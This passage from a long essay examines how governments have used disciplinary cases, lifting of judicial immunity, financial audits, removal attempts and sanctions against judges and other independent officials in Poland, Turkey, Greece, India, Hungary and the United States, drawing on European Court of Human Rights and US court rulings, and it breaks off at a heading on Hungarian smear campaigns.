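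An officeholder who wins a case late does not recover everything. Other judges took over Juszczyszyn's cases on the day he was suspended, and Panel II was not restored when Kovács returned. The officials responsible also risked little by losing, since the Polish state, rather than any of them, owed Juszczyszyn his €30,000.

Proceedings can harm a judge even if they lead to no penalty. The judge has to answer questions, find a lawyer and explain the matter to colleagues, and may wait years for the outcome. The Court of Justice of the EU recognised this in 2021, when it held that the mere prospect of a disciplinary investigation can put pressure on a judge who is deciding a case. The findings can also be used against the judge later. Hungary's integrity procedure could not impose a penalty and allowed no appeal, but two months after it ended with a finding against Kovács, Varga cited its conclusions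 as grounds for the assessment that led to his suspension.

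## Criminal charges and how far immunity held

A judge can lose pay and office in a disciplinary case, and a criminal charge can also lead to jail. Polish and Turkish law both required prosecutors to get permission before prosecuting a judge. This requirement failed in both countries, because the Polish body that gave permission was no longer independent and Turkish prosecutors relied on an exception instead of asking.

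### How permission works

A Polish prosecutor who suspects a judge of taking a bribe gathers evidence and then applies for a court's consent to bring a charge, which Article 181 of the constitution requires. The court decides only whether there is a reasonable suspicion that the judge committed the offence, and the losing side can appeal to a second panel. If the consent stands, the prosecutor may bring the charge, and an ordinary criminal court later decides whether the judge is guilty. The prosecutor needs separate consent to arrest the judge for questioning.

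When a court lifts a judge's immunity over an alleged intentional offence, it must also suspend the judge on reduced pay, whether or not a charge follows.

In 2020 the Disciplinary Chamber held the power to lift immunity. On 8 April the Court of Justice of the EU ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's powers in disciplinary cases against judges. The chamber went on hearing requests to lift immunity, so criminal prosecution remained possible. One of its judges later said the order did not cover these requests, but European judges' associations thought it plainly did.

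### Igor Tuleya

Igor Tuleya heard criminal cases at the Warsaw regional court. The accusation against him arose from a disputed vote in parliament. On 16 December 2016 opposition members blocked the rostrum in the lower house, and the speaker moved the session to the Column Hall for the vote on the 2017 budget. Opposition members complained to prosecutors that the majority had kept them out of the debate and that too few members might have been present for a valid vote. A Warsaw prosecutor closed the investigation in August 2017. Four people appealed, and Tuleya heard the appeal as a single judge.

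According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tuleya v. Poland* (2023), two television channels asked to record the hearing on 18 December 2017. Tuleya asked the prosecutor and the members' representatives whether they objected, and when none did, he let the journalists stay. He ordered the prosecutor to continue the investigation and explained his reasons aloud, quoting witness statements from the file. He added that some members of the majority might have given false testimony. The same day Krystyna Pawłowicz, a member of parliament for the majority, said in an interview that she hoped he would be the first judge to face proceedings in the new Disciplinary Chamber, which had not yet begun work.

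Within a month the State Prosecutor's Office was investigating Tuleya himself. It applied to lift his immunity two years later, on 17 February 2020, three days after the Muzzle Act came into force. Prosecutors wanted to charge him with exceeding his powers and with disclosing information from an investigation without their consent. The maximum sentence was three years in prison.

On 9 June 2020 a single judge of the Disciplinary Chamber refused to lift Tuleya's immunity. He reasoned that the law let a judge hold such a hearing in public, and that the offence of disclosure did not cover a judge who disclosed information in court proceedings. On 18 November a panel of three overturned this decision by two votes to one. It saw no abuse of power but found a reasonable suspicion of unlawful disclosure, because it read the law as keeping a prosecutor's investigation secret until it has finally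 ended. It said Tuleya should have spoken in general terms and put the details in his written reasons. The panel suspended him and cut his pay by 25%, although it found that his remarks had not threatened the public interest.

Ziobro, the justice minister, defended the result on the radio the next day. He said that only a prosecutor could release material from an investigation, and that equality before the law meant judges had to answer for crimes like everyone else. His legal point was arguable, since Polish courts and scholars had read the rules on public hearings differently. But appeal courts can settle such a disagreement without anyone prosecuting the judge.

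Prosecutors summoned Tuleya for 20 January, 10 February and 12 March 2021. On each date he went to their building, joined the demonstration outside and told reporters he would not go in. He had already said that submitting to questioning would mean recognising the chamber and its decision. The prosecutors then asked the chamber for permission to arrest him and bring him in by force.

On 22 April another single judge rejected the prosecutors' request. He accepted that Tuleya would not come voluntarily, but held that an arrest required its own finding of reasonable suspicion, and he found none. The prosecutors had never specified what Tuleya had revealed that the public did not already know. The prosecutor who ran the Column Hall investigation had testified that the remarks did not harm it.

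Polish courts disagreed about whether Tuleya had lost his immunity. In February 2021 the Warsaw Court of Appeal held that he remained a judge with full immunity, because the Disciplinary Chamber was not a court and could not remove it. Schab, the chief disciplinary officer, still kept Tuleya suspended. Ziobro had made Schab president of Tuleya's court two days before the chamber's November ruling.

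The prosecutors appealed against the refusal to let them arrest Tuleya, but so many of the chamber's judges withdrew that it could not form a panel. The appeal was still pending when the Chamber of Professional Liability took over in July 2022. On 29 November three of its judges, all of whom had joined the Supreme Court before parliament took control of judicial nominations, rejected the appeal. They held that Tuleya had acted within the law and committed no offence, and they ended his suspension and pay cut. He returned to his post the next day, after just over two years of suspension.

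They did not restore his immunity. Under the 2022 law the new chamber could review a suspension on its own initiative, but the loss of immunity only if the judge asked. In an April 2023 interview, Tuleya said that when he went to the State Prosecutor's Office as a witness, a prosecutor approached him in the corridor, invited him into an office and asked whether he could present the charges. Tuleya said he refused and left.

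On 6 July 2023, while the criminal case was still open, the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland had violated Tuleya's rights to a fair hearing, to private life and to free expression. It held that the right to a proper tribunal applies to decisions on immunity as well as to any later trial. It treated the complaint about his suspension as resolved, because the new chamber had acknowledged the breach and remedied it, but the loss of immunity still had consequences. On free expression, the court also considered five inquiries that disciplinary officers had opened into Tuleya in 2018, over matters that included a television interview, two public meetings and a question he had sent to the Court of Justice of the EU. None led to a disciplinary charge. The court concluded that the measures as a whole could amount to a "strategy aimed at intimidating (or even silencing)" him.

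### Beata Morawiec

In September 2020 prosecutors accused Beata Morawiec, a criminal judge in Kraków, of accepting a mobile phone from a defendant in return for a favourable judgment and of taking public money for a report she never wrote. Immunity should never block accusations of this kind. The bribery charge alone carried one to ten years in prison.

Morawiec was also in open conflict with the minister. In 2017 Ziobro had dismissed her as president of the Kraków regional court, and his ministry had announced that she had supervised it badly. She sued over the announcement and won at first instance in January 2019. She also headed the judges' association Themis, which had called on Ziobro to resign.

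A report by judges from the association Iustitia, quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Morawiec v. Poland* (2026), describes how anti-corruption agents and a prosecutor came to Morawiec's home with a search warrant at 6:30 one morning that September. She handed over her laptop and USB drives. She still had her immunity at the time, but Article 181 covers only criminal liability and detention, not searches.

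On 12 October 2020 a single judge of the Disciplinary Chamber lifted her immunity, suspended her and halved her pay, the largest cut the law allowed. On 7 June 2021 three judges of the same chamber reversed the decision. They found that the prosecutor had too little evidence and that the main witness had often changed his testimony. They added that some of her conduct might have raised disciplinary questions if the time limit had not passed. By then her suspension had lasted 238 days. After she returned, the president of her court moved her without her consent out of the appeal division, where she had worked for 20 years. The criminal case ended in January 2022 without a charge against her.

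Poland's lawyers told the European Court of Human Rights that the case was part of an investigation into corruption at the Kraków Court of Appeal and had nothing to do with her opinions. They said the investigation had begun in 2016 and that prosecutors had charged almost sixty people. They also argued that lifting immunity was only a preliminary step and that she had won in the end.

The court ruled unanimously for Morawiec on 5 February 2026 and found violations of the same three rights as in Tuleya's case. Her 2021 victory had not remedied the unfair hearing, because the judges who ruled for her had the same defective appointments and had rejected her objection to the chamber. The court also considered that the proceedings could be a "disguised sanction" for her public criticism. It took into account that the prosecutors answered to the minister she had criticised, that the allegations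 had failed on appeal, and that the chamber had lifted her immunity and Tuleya's only 37 days apart. It awarded her €21,000 plus costs.

The inference about motive is weaker in Morawiec's case than in Tuleya's. Prosecutors can bring a poor case through carelessness, and the wider Kraków investigation was large and had started before she became head of Themis. The court did not decide whether she had taken a phone, and noted only that no proceedings had established any misconduct. The finding about the chamber is firmer. Morawiec lost her work and half her pay before any independent body had tested the suspicion against her.

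Three of the chamber's five rulings on the two judges went against the prosecutors. The other two kept Tuleya from his cases for two years and Morawiec from hers for almost eight months.

### The arrests of July 2016 in Turkey

On the night of 15 July 2016 a group in the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow the government. Soldiers bombarded parliament and the presidential compound, attacked the hotel where President Erdoğan was staying and fired at demonstrators. The violence killed more than 250 people and injured more than 2,500, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Alparslan Altan v. Turkey* (2019). The authorities blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, whom they described as a terrorist organisation and a "parallel state", but Gülen denied any involvement in the coup attempt.

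The next day the Ankara chief prosecutor sent the police a list of judges and prosecutors to detain. The HSYK held an extraordinary meeting and suspended thousands of them within hours. An emergency decree published on 23 July then let the HSYK dismiss any judge or prosecutor it considered linked to a terrorist organisation. The 2016 figures below come from the Altan judgment and the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Turan and Others v. Turkey* (2021), and the 2017 figures come from a Constitutional Court ruling reported by the news site Turkish Minute.

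| Date | Measure | Judges and prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2016 | Suspended by the HSYK | 2,735 |
| From 16 July 2016 | Taken into custody and then pre-trial detention, by the government's account | About 3,000, including two Constitutional Court judges and more than 160 from two other top courts |
| 24 August 2016 | Dismissed by the HSYK | 2,847 |
| Following months | Dismissed | A further 1,393 |
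| By July 2017 | Investigated since the coup attempt | 4,664 |
| By July 2017 | Placed in pre-trial detention | 2,431 |
| By July 2017 | Released pending trial | 1,311 |

The two counts of detentions differ, perhaps because they cover different groups or times. Dismissal totals also vary. The 2016 figures add up to 4,240, while Turkish Minute gives 4,424 in one place and more than 4,500 in another for the period to July 2017.

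### How suspected membership became "caught in the act"

Turkish judges had procedural immunity too, and it was strongest for members of the top courts. Prosecutors could investigate a member of the Court of Cassation, the highest court for criminal cases, only if a board of that court agreed. Members of the Supreme Administrative Court had similar protection, and for Constitutional Court judges the decision lay with their own court. These rules covered both private and official offences. Lower-court judges had narrower protection, which according to the government applied only to offences connected with their work. All these rules had an exception for judges caught in the act of a serious crime.

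Turkish courts brought the arrested judges under that exception in four steps:

1. Membership of an armed organisation is a continuing offence, so a member goes on committing it until they leave.
2. A suspected member is therefore committing the offence at the moment of arrest.
3. Police who arrest someone during an offence have caught that person in the act.
4. The exception applies, and the prosecutor needs nobody's permission.

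The Court of Cassation endorsed this reasoning in a leading judgment of October 2017, more than a year after the arrests. In 2019 it added that nobody needs to have witnessed a criminal act, as long as the authorities knew, at the time of the arrest, of conduct that showed continuing membership. The Constitutional Court put more weight on the coup attempt itself, reasoning that the arrests took place while the state was still trying to suppress it.

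Both versions are flawed because they let a suspicion remove the procedure for testing it. The permission requirement exists so that someone other than the prosecutor examines the evidence before an arrest. On the Turkish courts' reading, a judge whom police find asleep at home has been caught in the act if the prosecutor suspects membership. Law and Pluralism's *Tercan v. Turkey* (2021), a summary of a case brought by another Constitutional Court judge, notes that this reasoning could apply to anyone with immunity, including members of parliament.

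### Alparslan Altan

Alparslan Altan had been a Constitutional Court judge since 2010 and its vice-president for four years. Police arrested him on 16 July 2016. Prosecutors at first suspected him of trying to overthrow the constitutional order and of belonging to Gülen's organisation. At a hearing on 20 July, his lawyer asked whether the request to detain him was based on the attempted overthrow, and the magistrate said it was not. The lawyer replied that nobody had caught Altan in the act, and that only the Constitutional Court could handle the investigation. The magistrate sent Altan and 13 other suspects to pre-trial detention in a single order, on the ground that membership was a continuing offence.

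On 4 August the Constitutional Court dismissed him. It relied on "information from the social environment" and on a "common opinion" that had formed over time among its members about his links to the organisation.

The witness statements against Altan date from after his detention. Two anonymous witnesses and a fellow suspect said they believed he belonged to the network. Prosecutors also cited mobile phone signals and other people's messages on ByLock, a messaging service they associated with Gülen's followers. One witness recalled that, as a judge, Altan wrote a dissent whenever a decision did not go his way. The fellow suspect had become convinced that Altan was a member because he was always in the minority in cases involving the network's members.

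Functional immunity is meant to protect dissents like these. The prosecutors could fairly argue that a judge who votes under orders from a secret organisation does not deserve it, but a record of dissents cannot show whether a judge was following orders or simply disagreed with colleagues.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled in Altan's favour on 16 April 2019, on a complaint he had made in January 2017. He was still in detention at the time of the ruling. Turkut (2019), then a doctoral researcher at Ghent University, summarised the judgment as finding that his initial detention was unlawful and not supported by reasonable suspicion. The court's case note, *Alparslan Altan v. Turkey* (2019), refers to an "unreasonable extension" of the idea of being caught in the act.

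### The 427 applicants in Turan

*Turan and Others* applied the same principle to 427 judges and prosecutors. The magistrates who detained them had relied mainly on their suspension and on the Ankara chief prosecutor's request for an investigation. For some, they also cited witness statements or signs of ByLock use. The main reasoning was close to circular, because the prosecutor's investigation had prompted the suspensions, which then served as evidence for detaining the people under investigation.

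The European Court of Human Rights' later judgment in *Case of Acar and Others v. Turkey* (2022) lists the evidence behind the first detention of each of 50 applicants. For 45 of them, the only evidence was the decision to suspend them or withdraw their powers. For three it was only alleged ByLock use, and for two it was both. The court held that neither kind of evidence established a reasonable suspicion.

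The coup attempt that preceded *Turan* was real and deadly, and prosecutors feared that suspects would flee. The Turkish government argued that Gülen's followers had infiltrated the courts and took instructions from the organisation when they handled cases, which, if true, would have denied people a fair trial. It also pointed out that Turkish courts had treated membership of a terrorist organisation as a continuing offence well before 2016, in cases about other organisations. For judges in the lower courts, it further argued that membership was a private offence, so prosecutors would not have needed permission even without the exception.

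On 23 November 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that the initial detentions were unlawful, although it accepted that the coup attempt had created an emergency threatening the life of the nation and that national courts normally interpret national law. The Turkish code's definition of being caught in the act did not cover these arrests. Neither the government nor the Constitutional Court had claimed that police arrested the applicants during or immediately after an act directly linked to the coup. The detention orders had not relied on the argument about private offences.

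In a separate opinion, Judge Pauliine Koskelo found that the government had contradicted itself by accusing the judges of deciding cases on the organisation's orders while classing their membership as a private matter unconnected with their work. Judge Saadet Yüksel had dissented in an earlier case because she did not think the irregularity was serious enough to make a lower-court judge's detention unlawful. In *Turan* she nevertheless followed the court's ruling in that case for consistency.

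The judgment did not decide whether the applicants were guilty. By then Turkish courts had convicted most of them of membership and acquitted about sixteen, and most appeals were still pending. The court also did not examine their other complaints, including the claim that they had been under no reasonable suspicion, because it had thousands of similar applications and feared that examining each one would overwhelm it. Koskelo voted for this outcome "with great misgivings". She wrote that international supervision reaches its practical limits when violations happen on a large scale and national courts offer no remedy.

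### Capturing the body and going around it

In Poland, almost three years passed between the start of the investigation into Tuleya and the loss of his immunity. Even a captured chamber had to hold hearings, give reasons and allow appeals, and at each step a member could refuse. One member did, which kept Tuleya from arrest. The Turkish process was much faster and targeted thousands of people at once, because nobody outside the prosecution had to agree before the police acted.

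Capturing a body, unlike bypassing it, gives a government a decision that looks regular. Ziobro could say that a chamber of the Supreme Court had examined Tuleya's conduct and found grounds for a charge. The threat of prosecution can also intimidate an officeholder without a charge. The Court of Justice of the EU said this in June 2023 about prosecutions that a body of doubtful independence might authorise, as it had earlier about disciplinary investigations.

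Probably few of the Turkish judges would have stayed free if prosecutors had asked for permission. The HSYK suspended 2,735 people in a day, and a day later the boards of the two other top courts withdrew the powers of the members on the prosecutor's list. The Constitutional Court dismissed Altan within three weeks and later rejected his complaint about his detention. These bodies would probably have agreed to most requests, but a request would have obliged prosecutors to present some evidence about each person, and the list in *Acar* suggests that they had very little for many of them.

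### Whether immunity shelters corrupt officials

When the Disciplinary Chamber restored Morawiec's immunity, Ziobro complained that ordinary law no longer applied to judges. Another minister said that she should have wanted a public hearing to clear her name. Both had a point, because if a body refuses permission to prosecute, no criminal court hears the evidence, so a corrupt judge may escape and an innocent one may never get an acquittal. The Venice Commission's preference for giving judges only functional immunity reflects a similar concern.

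Defenders of procedural immunity can reply that who lifts it matters more than how many offences it covers. The Turkish arrests support this view. Police detained top-court judges, who had wide immunity, at the same time and on much the same grounds as lower-court judges, whose immunity was narrower. In Poland, immunity covered every offence, but Tuleya still lost his over remarks he made in his own courtroom. Two years later, under the same constitutional rule, three properly appointed judges concluded that he had committed no crime. An independent body can also allow a well-founded bribery case to proceed, however wide the immunity is.

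The Turkish cases add the condition that prosecutors must not decide when the exception applies, because an independent body cannot protect a judge whose case never reaches it.

A body that is independent of the government can still favour colleagues, and these cases do not show how often an honest body would wrongly protect a corrupt judge. The low standard of proof reduces that risk, since a prosecutor needs to show only a reasonable suspicion. In Morawiec's case, the prosecutor failed to show even that on appeal, before a chamber that the government's own reforms had created.

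## Tax, asset and financial investigations

Procedural immunity does not stop an auditor from examining a judge's finances, and most officials outside the courts have no such immunity. A government can therefore use a financial inquiry against an election commissioner, a statistician, or a judge whose immunity is intact.

### Why money inquiries suit the purpose

Almost anyone who owns a home and files tax returns has made a paperwork mistake, and officeholders have more paperwork than most people because many must declare their assets every year. Polish judges must list cash, real estate, shares and any movable item worth more than 10,000 złoty (about €2,300), and the state publishes nearly all of it. An investigator can compare these declarations with bank and land records until something fails to match. A missing car or a wrongly valued flat may be due to carelessness or concealment, and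 establishing which can take years.

These investigations also affect people who never held public office. Married couples often own property jointly, so an audit of a judge can lawfully cover the judge's spouse. Investigators may also question parents, accountants and business partners. None of them has tenure or immunity, and their distress gives the officeholder a reason to yield even if the accusation is baseless.

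Financial checks look neutral because everyone pays tax, and an officeholder who objects seems to have something to hide. They are also often necessary, because corrupt officials do conceal money. The Polish government said it had made judges' asset declarations public to follow a recommendation from GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body. An audit alone is therefore weak evidence of intimidation. Better evidence comes from how officials chose the target, how they behaved during the inquiry and what they found.

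### Waldemar Żurek

Waldemar Żurek was a judge at the Kraków regional court. Fellow judges elected him to the National Council of the Judiciary in 2010 and 2014, and he became its spokesman in 2014. After Law and Justice won the 2015 election, he was one of the main public critics of its plans for the courts. (He became justice minister under the next government, in July 2025.) To decide whether Poland had violated his freedom of expression, the European Court of Human Rights considered four measures that the authorities took while he was speaking out (*Żurek v. Poland*, 2022).

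| Measure | What happened | The government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of his asset declarations | The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau requested his declarations in November 2016, audited them from April 2017 to January 2018 and sent a report to prosecutors in April 2018 | A routine check, prompted by irregularities in the declarations |
| Inspection of his work as a judge | The Ministry of Justice asked for his case statistics in April 2017; the president of the appeal court found nothing wrong | The ministry had received information about irregularities |
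| Loss of his post as the Kraków court's spokesman | The court's new president dismissed him from it | A legitimate decision that did not affect his work as a judge |
| Publication of his asset declaration | The authorities lifted its confidentiality | Transparency rules that applied to all judges |

When Żurek learned of the bureau's request in December 2016, he asked whether the check was routine and what its legal basis was. In February he wrote again to ask who had ordered it and when it would end. In August his lawyer was still waiting for a reply to this second letter. On 12 April 2017 the media quoted the bureau's spokesperson as saying that an audit had begun, although the formal authorisation is dated the following day.

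On 19 April officers walked into a meeting at the council's offices to serve the authorisation on Żurek. His lawyer had written the day before that he would come if summoned but was busy until 27 April. The government said that officers had tried many times to meet him at home and at court, that he had avoided them, and that he had refused to leave the meeting room when they asked.

The audit was supposed to last three months but ran into the following January. Meanwhile, the tax authorities opened their own audit and prosecutors questioned Żurek's elderly parents. The anti-corruption bureau also examined the finances of his wife, who was in late pregnancy. A Warsaw court authorised the bureau to collect the couple's data from nearly 300 banks and financial institutions. According to Żurek, officers questioned his accountant without making a record and tracked down a man who had bought a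 tractor from him many years earlier. They also looked into land he had bought 22 years before, although the audit formally covered only his declarations from 2012 to 2017.

Żurek objected to the bureau's report and refused to sign it. The government said the report described irregularities that prosecutors needed to assess under criminal law, while Żurek believed the bureau had sent it to prosecutors only so that they could forward it to the tax office. He never heard of any resulting investigation. According to Notes from Poland, the Strasbourg court observed that the audit had gone on for 17 months without concrete results. That period runs from the first request for documents to the report's arrival at the prosecutor's office.

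The inspection of Żurek's work started with an anonymous letter that reached the ministry on 28 April 2017. Its writer praised the minister's reforms and passed on a rumour that Żurek was hardly ever in the courtroom. The next day, a Saturday, the ministry asked the Kraków appeal court how many hearings he had held, how many cases he had finished and whether assistants helped him. Less than two weeks later, the court's president reported finding no irregularities and no complaints about delays.

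The government's explanation of the audit was at least plausible. It said the bureau had reviewed judges' declarations systematically in 2016 and had selected six judges, including Żurek, after two stages of analysis. It said that contacting banks was standard procedure, that the bureau had to include his wife because the couple owned property jointly, and that other people around him gave statements voluntarily. The bureau had carried out 37 audits of declarations in 2017 by mid-May, so Żurek was not the only target. However, the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *Control of asset declarations of judge Waldemar Żurek*, its public notice of the audit, gave no example of an irregularity. A routine check of recent declarations also does not easily explain why the bureau was interested in a land purchase from the 1990s.

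A court that examined the four measures one at a time might have accepted an innocent explanation for each. Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, who intervened in the case, urged the Strasbourg court to consider them together. He argued that if several state bodies act against a judge while the judge is criticising the government, the timing is evidence of a link, and the government should have to disprove that link.

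The court considered the whole sequence of events against the background of laws that had weakened judicial independence. It concluded that the measures together could amount to a strategy to intimidate or silence Żurek, and it later reached the same conclusion in Tuleya's case. It also concluded that the measures against Żurek would discourage other judges from joining the debate. It therefore found a violation of his freedom of expression. One judge, Wojtyczek, wrote in *Affaire Żurek c. Pologne* that he would not have counted the loss of the spokesman's post as interference with Żurek's freedom of speech, because a court president may end that appointment at any time, but that he did count the other three measures.

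The court also found that Poland had denied Żurek access to a court over the loss of his seat on the council. Parliament's new law had ended his term on 6 March 2018, 15 days early, and he had no way to challenge this.

The finding about intimidation is a strong inference from the timing and accumulation of the measures against Żurek. Unlike Juszczyszyn, he did not rely on Article 18, so the court did not have to decide whether silencing him was their main purpose.

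### Officials outside the courts in Greece, India and Hungary

Andreas Georgiou left the International Monetary Fund in 2010 to run Greece's statistics office, ELSTAT. That November he put the government's 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, up from the 13.6% published in April, and the EU's statistics office accepted the figure. In September 2011 a member of ELSTAT's board accused him of inflating the deficit, and prosecutors opened an investigation. They never alleged that he had enriched himself. In 2013 they charged him with making false statements that caused the Greek state enormous losses, a felony punishable by up to life in prison.

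Panels of judges dropped the felony charge more than once, and the supreme court reopened it each time until it was finally dismissed in 2019. In 2017, an appeal court gave Georgiou a suspended two-year sentence for a lesser offence, breach of duty, because he had published the figures without a vote of ELSTAT's board. He argued that European statistical rules left that decision to the head of the office. In March 2023, more than 11 years into the dispute, the European Court of Human Rights held that the proceedings had been unfair because the Greek supreme court had not explained why it refused to refer the question to the Court of Justice of the EU.

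Georgiou's accusers said that an exaggerated deficit had led to harsher austerity, which would have been a serious wrong. The Strasbourg judgment concerned the fairness of the proceedings and did not find that prosecutors had an improper motive. People suspect one because the prosecutors persisted after repeated dismissals and because politicians stood to benefit from blaming a statistician for the crisis. Some of the prosecutors may also have simply believed the accusation.

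Ashok Lavasa was one of India's three election commissioners during the general election of April and May 2019. His two colleagues cleared the prime minister, Narendra Modi, and Amit Shah, then president of the ruling party, of several alleged breaches of the campaign rules. Lavasa dissented, and the commission refused his request to include his dissents in its published orders. Within months the income tax department sent notices to his wife and sister and to a company connected with his son. It asked his wife, a former banker, about her income, including fees from company directorships. Tax officials said they were checking discrepancies in her returns, and she said she had paid all the tax she owed.

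No charge against Lavasa became public. In August 2020 he resigned to become a vice-president of the Asian Development Bank, about eight months before he was due, by seniority, to become chief election commissioner. The case for reprisal rests almost entirely on the order of events and the choice of relatives. Holding several directorships can raise genuine tax questions, and Lavasa may have wanted the new job. But the constitutional protection that made him hard to remove did not shield his relatives from a tax inquiry.

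In 2009 the press reported that András Simor, governor of Hungary's central bank since 2007, held part of his wealth through a company in Cyprus. The reports exposed him to criticism, though Simor said his investments were legal. After winning the 2010 election, Fidesz renewed its calls for him to resign. That summer parliament capped public salaries at 2 million forints a month, which cut his pay by about 75%. The European Central Bank objected that changing a sitting governor's pay could threaten his independence. Simor refused to resign and served until his term ended in March 2013.

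The government presented the pay cap as an austerity measure for all senior public officials, and the public could reasonably ask why the official responsible for the forint kept money abroad. Fidesz politicians had said openly that they wanted Simor to leave. It is less certain that they designed the cap to push him out, since it affected many other people.

### Lisa Cook and Jerome Powell

President Donald Trump has repeatedly demanded that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lower interest rates. Lisa Cook is one of its seven governors. Her term runs until 2038, and the law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause".

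On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, a Trump appointee who heads the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. According to Fortune (2025), he alleged that in 2021, the year before she joined the Federal Reserve, she had claimed homes in both Ann Arbor and Atlanta as her primary residence. Lenders often charge more for a mortgage on a second home, so a false claim could have saved her money. Cook denies the accusation.

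Less than half an hour after Pulte's post, Trump demanded Cook's resignation. Five days later he announced that he had fired her. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111 years. He wrote that she might have made false statements and that the public needed full confidence in the honesty of the people who set policy. In September Sarah Lynch reported for Reuters that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation and that grand juries in Georgia and Michigan had issued subpoenas.

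Cook sued, and a court order kept her in office. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Cook*, five of the nine Supreme Court justices left that order in place because Trump had not given her proper notice of the evidence or a chance to answer it. They rejected the government's argument that courts could not review a president's reasons. They also rejected Cook's narrow definition of "cause", which would have excluded private conduct from before she took office.

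In the majority's view, whether misconduct justifies removing a governor depends partly on how serious it is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Otherwise "any perceived or alleged misstep (past or present)" could serve as a pretext for removal, and governors would have this in mind when they voted. The court did not decide whether the mortgage allegation met its standard. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, taking the view that apparent mortgage fraud was sufficient cause (Lucas, 2026, *High Court Makes High-Stakes Ruling in Federal Reserve Case*).

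A footnote in the ruling suggested that Trump could try again to dismiss Cook if he gave her notice and a chance to respond. On 9 October 2026 he set up a "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether there was cause to dismiss her (Rugaber 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve’s Lisa Cook*). Its three members are Trump's chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and the woman he appointed to lead the federal agency on employment discrimination. No prosecutor had charged Cook by mid-October, according to *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber 2026).

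On 6 November the Justice Department and Cook's lawyers jointly asked a judge to pause the lawsuit, Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported. The committee had told Cook that it might draw adverse conclusions if she did not attend its hearing. Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, replied that she had no legal duty to attend an unfair hearing and that the committee appeared to be a front for a decision Trump had already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The headline of CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* suggests she might still attend on different terms. The hearing is set for 14 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14* (2026). The dispute was still unresolved in early December, more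 than 15 months after Pulte's letter.

The Supreme Court did not rule on Trump's motive. The argument that he wanted Cook's seat rests on his demands for lower rates and on how quickly he acted. Pulte had also made mortgage allegations against other opponents of Trump, including Senator Adam Schiff and New York's attorney general, Letitia James. The administration answers that a person who may have deceived a lender should not help run the central bank. That would be a serious objection if the deception were proved, but Trump tried to dismiss her before anyone had tested the evidence.

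Prosecutors investigated whether Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had lied in brief testimony about an expensive renovation of the bank's buildings. Powell said in January 2026 that the threat of charges was a response to the bank's refusal to set interest rates as the president wished. A judge later threw out the subpoenas.

The prosecutor in charge, Jeanine Pirro, dropped the investigation a month before Powell's term as chair was due to end. She said she expected a full report soon and would restart the case if the facts justified it. Politics probably influenced the timing. The administration was trying to get Kevin Warsh confirmed as the next chair, and Scripps News reported that Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator, had refused to support advancing a nomination during the investigation. Another Republican, Thom Tillis, had accused Trump of undermining the Federal Reserve's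 independence.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general cleared Powell on 30 September 2026 (Brown, 2026, *Fed watchdog clears former chair Powell in renovation probe*). He found no grounds for a criminal referral and no administrative misconduct, but he did find lax oversight, so the government's concern about the renovation had some basis. Two days later the Justice Department said it was not reopening the criminal case, but the attorney general, Todd Blanche, left open the possibility of looking further into how the bank had overseen the work (Reuters, 2026, *DOJ will not reopen criminal probe into Fed’s Powell, spokesperson says*).

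### US sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court

A government cannot discipline or audit the judges of an international court, but it can cut them off from its own banks and companies. The United States has done this to judges of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. In February 2025 Trump signed an order that allowed sanctions on people involved in the court's investigations of Americans or allies such as Israel. By the end of that year his administration had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors.

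The sanctions freeze any property a judge has in the United States and forbid American people and companies to provide the judge with money, goods or services. The government can impose them without a hearing, and they have no fixed end. They also affect judges far outside the United States because Visa, Mastercard and the companies behind many everyday websites are American. European banks may also avoid sanctioned customers because they need access to dollar payments.

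Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told *Le Monde* in November 2025 that companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. When he booked a hotel in France through Expedia, the company cancelled the booking within hours. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost the use of her credit cards, and e-books she had bought disappeared from her device. Nobody had accused either judge of financial wrongdoing. The audit of Żurek examined his finances but did not stop him from using his money.

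The US government announced its motive in these cases, so it does not have to be inferred from timing. When it sanctioned the first four judges in June 2025, the State Department named the decisions it objected to. Two of the judges had authorised an investigation that covered US personnel in Afghanistan, and the other two had approved arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant.

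The US government argues that the International Criminal Court has no authority over citizens of countries that never joined it, such as the United States and Israel, and that its cases put American soldiers and officials at risk. The court responds that it may try crimes committed on its members' territory, whoever commits them, and it counts Afghanistan and Palestine as members. This is a genuine legal dispute, and states can contest jurisdiction before the court itself. US sanctions instead penalise individual judges for their rulings, and neither the court nor the judges' own governments can lift them.

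## Smear campaigns in Hungary, Turkey and Poland

A smear campaign is coordinated publication meant to discredit a person rather than answer that person's decisions or arguments. Anyone with a blog can start one, whereas audits, charges and sanctions require someone with legal power over the target or the target's money. Immunity does not protect against smear campaigns, and tenure protects a judge's post but not their reputation.

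The best-documented case is Hungarian, because two human rights groups collected hundreds of articles from a 2022 campaign against two judges and sent them to the Council of Europe. The submission was part of an older dispute over András Baka, who lost his post as president of Hungary's Supreme Court early, after criticising the government's changes to the courts. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights found that Hungary had violated his rights. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Renewed smear campaigns against judges show lack of guarantees* explains the groups' argument that Hungary has still not protected judges who speak out.

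### August 2022: an interview and a Wikipedia page

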